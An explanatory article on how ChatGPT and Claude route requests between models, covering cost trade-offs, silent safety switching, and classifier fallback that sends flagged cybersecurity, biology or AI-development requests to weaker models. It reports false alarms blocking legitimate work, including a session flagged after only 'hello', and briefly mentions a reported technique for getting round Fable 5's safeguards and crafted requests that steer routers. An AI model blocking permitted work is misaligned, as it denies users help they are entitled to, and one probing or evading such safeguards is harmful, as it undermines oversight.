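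| Plan, late November 2026 | Does Instant add reasoning automatically? | How the user gets more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | "Think" button |
| Plus and Pro | No | Thinking slider |
| Business | Yes, with a setting to control it | Model menu |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, unless the organisation has set up specialised medical routing | Model menu |

For most paying users, the slider also no longer chooses between models. When they select GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the separate Pro level uses GPT-6 Astra. This is close to OpenAI's plan, stated in the GPT-5 system card, to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into a single model. A model that can reason for a short or a long time leaves less for a router to do, so the end of switching doesn't prove that the router chose badly.

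### Who pays for the better answer

A router usually picks the model with the highest expected quality minus λ times cost. In ChatGPT, OpenAI chooses λ, and users can't see its value. A company that charges a flat subscription or nothing pays for the computing itself, while its users get the wrong answers, so it may choose a higher λ than they would.

The GPT-5 router is weak evidence for this suspicion because it increased use of the expensive model. Free users moved back to the cheaper model when OpenAI removed the router. But a router that sends 7% of requests to a better model may still send too few, and nobody outside the company can check without knowing which requests needed the better model.

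A company that charges for use, such as by the token, may instead earn more by routing requests to an expensive model, even when a cheap one could answer them. ChatGPT Business customers have a milder version of this problem, because reasoning that ChatGPT adds automatically can count towards their allowance while the menu still shows Instant.

### Sensitive conversations

A service can also route by risk, sending each request to the model that can answer it most safely, whatever the cost or difficulty. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI reported that in its tests, its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

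By the end of the month, users had noticed ChatGPT switching models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system, in a statement that Willison reproduces. He said ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user would have to suspect a switch to think of asking.

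Turley's description covers much more than acute distress, as The Decoder pointed out. Someone writing about a parent's funeral is discussing an emotional topic but may be in no danger. Cdr.cz's *OpenAI čelí kritice*, a Czech news report, describes paying users who complained that they couldn't turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it happened, including one who called the model menu mere theatre.

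Users also found references to an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, one user's investigation that hasn't been peer reviewed, claims that data from the service confirmed silent switching to this model. Turley's statement supports its main claim that switching took place, but doesn't mention a model with that name.

Some users complained that the switches were unnecessary, but their complaints don't show how many actually were. Missed cases are even harder to see from outside, because if the system fails to detect a user in distress, the conversation continues with the model the user chose.

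Switching models mid-conversation can upset people even if the new answer is better. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o for an hour about a divorce may get one reply from another model in a noticeably cooler tone before GPT-4o returns. Tests that score separate requests for accuracy would miss this because they include no earlier conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem with its ordinary models. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI introduced the thinking slider, it said it wanted fast and reasoned answers to feel like one model, not two with different tones.

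Routing isn't the only cause of such changes. In late 2026, OpenAI began testing a version of ChatGPT that merges its Chat and Work modes. TechRadar's *'Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone'* reports similar complaints from early users.

OpenAI kept safety switching when it ended most other switching. The September 2026 release note and the October help page both say ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. The late November version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* no longer includes that statement, but that doesn't mean the switching has stopped.

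### Flagged security work

Starting with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI has sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less skilled at cyberattacks.

Routing usually sends demanding requests to the stronger model, but services that send security requests flagged as possible misuse to a weaker model do the opposite. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it, so a false alarm can leave a defender with the weaker model for the work that most needs the stronger one.

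At first the checks often applied to whole accounts, so a programmer could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex and have to verify their identity to get it back. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Only an early test version of the command-line tool initially displayed a message when it rerouted a request, although OpenAI promised to add notices everywhere within days. Developers whose software called a model through the API could see in their logs which model had responded.

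OpenAI acknowledged that the system might flag legitimate work, and expected it to affect a very small share of traffic. In an example from OpenAI's later description of GPT-5.5, a user asks for a demonstration of a published vulnerability to confirm that a fix works on a system they have permission to test. The standard model displays a notice that it has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. Users with verified access can get help with the task.

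For newer cyber models in the API, OpenAI can instead limit access temporarily while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI notes that these safeguards differ from the ones in Codex, its programming tool. Developers therefore can't assume that both products handle flagged work the same way.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous requests through.

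### What "fallback" means in Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company considered it capable enough in biology and cybersecurity to need special safeguards. In Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, "fallback" means that a classifier blocks a request and Claude runs it again on a less capable model, in the same conversation. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have similar checks, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes. This was the arrangement in October 2026:

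| Flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Certain work on developing leading LLMs | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model may answer | Claude refuses | Claude refuses |

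When Claude switches models, it displays a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, whereas Turley described ChatGPT's safety routing as temporary. Switching back may fail because the flagged request remains in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

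Users can turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to another model. This suits someone who would rather have no answer than one from a model they didn't choose.

In the API, switching is off by default. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how developers can detect a block and set up a fallback. Until they set one up, a blocked request returns status code 200, the standard web code for success, along with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only the status code could treat a blocked request as a finished answer.

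Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, according to a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. An individual user's experience can differ greatly from that average. A novelist may never trigger the classifiers, while Anthropic advises professional biologists against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for research.

Some false alarms had no obvious cause. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, even when he had typed only "hello!". Anthropic's classifiers also read memory, files and search results, so text that the user didn't type can trigger them, but Famulare reported that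 no files or tool results were present. A single report can't show how common the problem was.

Fable 5's safeguards also failed to stop a technique for getting around them, which Amazon reported. Anthropic described the technique when it brought the model back after withdrawing it for a time. It said that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles others, or how many additional harmless requests it blocks.

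### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people using it to develop leading LLMs. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude still answered these requests, but Anthropic limited how effective the answers were without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Within days, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Its explanation, which Willison quotes, was based on a real trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so the company needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and affect fewer innocent users.

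The case for disclosure is that users need to know when to distrust an answer. An engineer who gets weak advice from a model known for strong advice may conclude that the idea was bad. If the block were visible, they could rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

The concern about probing applies beyond this case: people can deliberately steer routers with crafted requests, and researchers are studying defences.

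### Testing one model and using another

Fallback also complicates benchmark scores, because a test of Fable 5 may include answers from Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter, evaluators had to search those logs to find out which model had answered.

Vals AI, a testing company, published Fable 5's scores under two methods of counting the requests it refused. When Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead, the score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond was 93.18%, the second highest. When each refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, in 94th place. The score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a customer who looked at just that index would miss the problem in science.

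Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5 alone. The higher score is close to what users get with fallback turned on, and the lower one is closer to what a developer gets without it. A biology company and a law firm could reasonably rely on different scores.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The five-point difference doesn't measure the effect of switching models, because the tasks were different and the ones that triggered the safeguards may have been harder.

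GPT-5 had a similar problem without any blocking. Developers could reach gpt-5-thinking directly through the API, so a published score could describe that model even though most free users' requests went to the fast one. A score can also become outdated while the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in August 2026, which could change the answers to biology questions.

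### Finding out which model answered

Users can't easily tell a bad routing decision from an ordinary mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* points out that two people with identical screens may get answers from different models, and that reaching a usage limit can also cause a switch. In June 2026, ChatGPT always showed a record of its thinking when a user selected Thinking manually. It did not always show one when Instant had passed a request to Thinking and the reasoning was short, so even a user looking for signs of a switch could miss it.

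Users can't always tell from a service's help pages which model is answering them. According to OpenAI's release note of 7 October 2026, free users would get GPT-6 Luna, but in late November its help page on models still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them. One of the pages may be out of date.

A label on every answer, like the one Anthropic adds after a fallback, would easily solve this part of the problem, but it wouldn't show whether the router chose well. To test that, a company could turn its router off for a small random group of users and publish how their answers compared with everyone else's. If the report about daily users is right, OpenAI has probably run a comparison like this, but it hasn't published the results.
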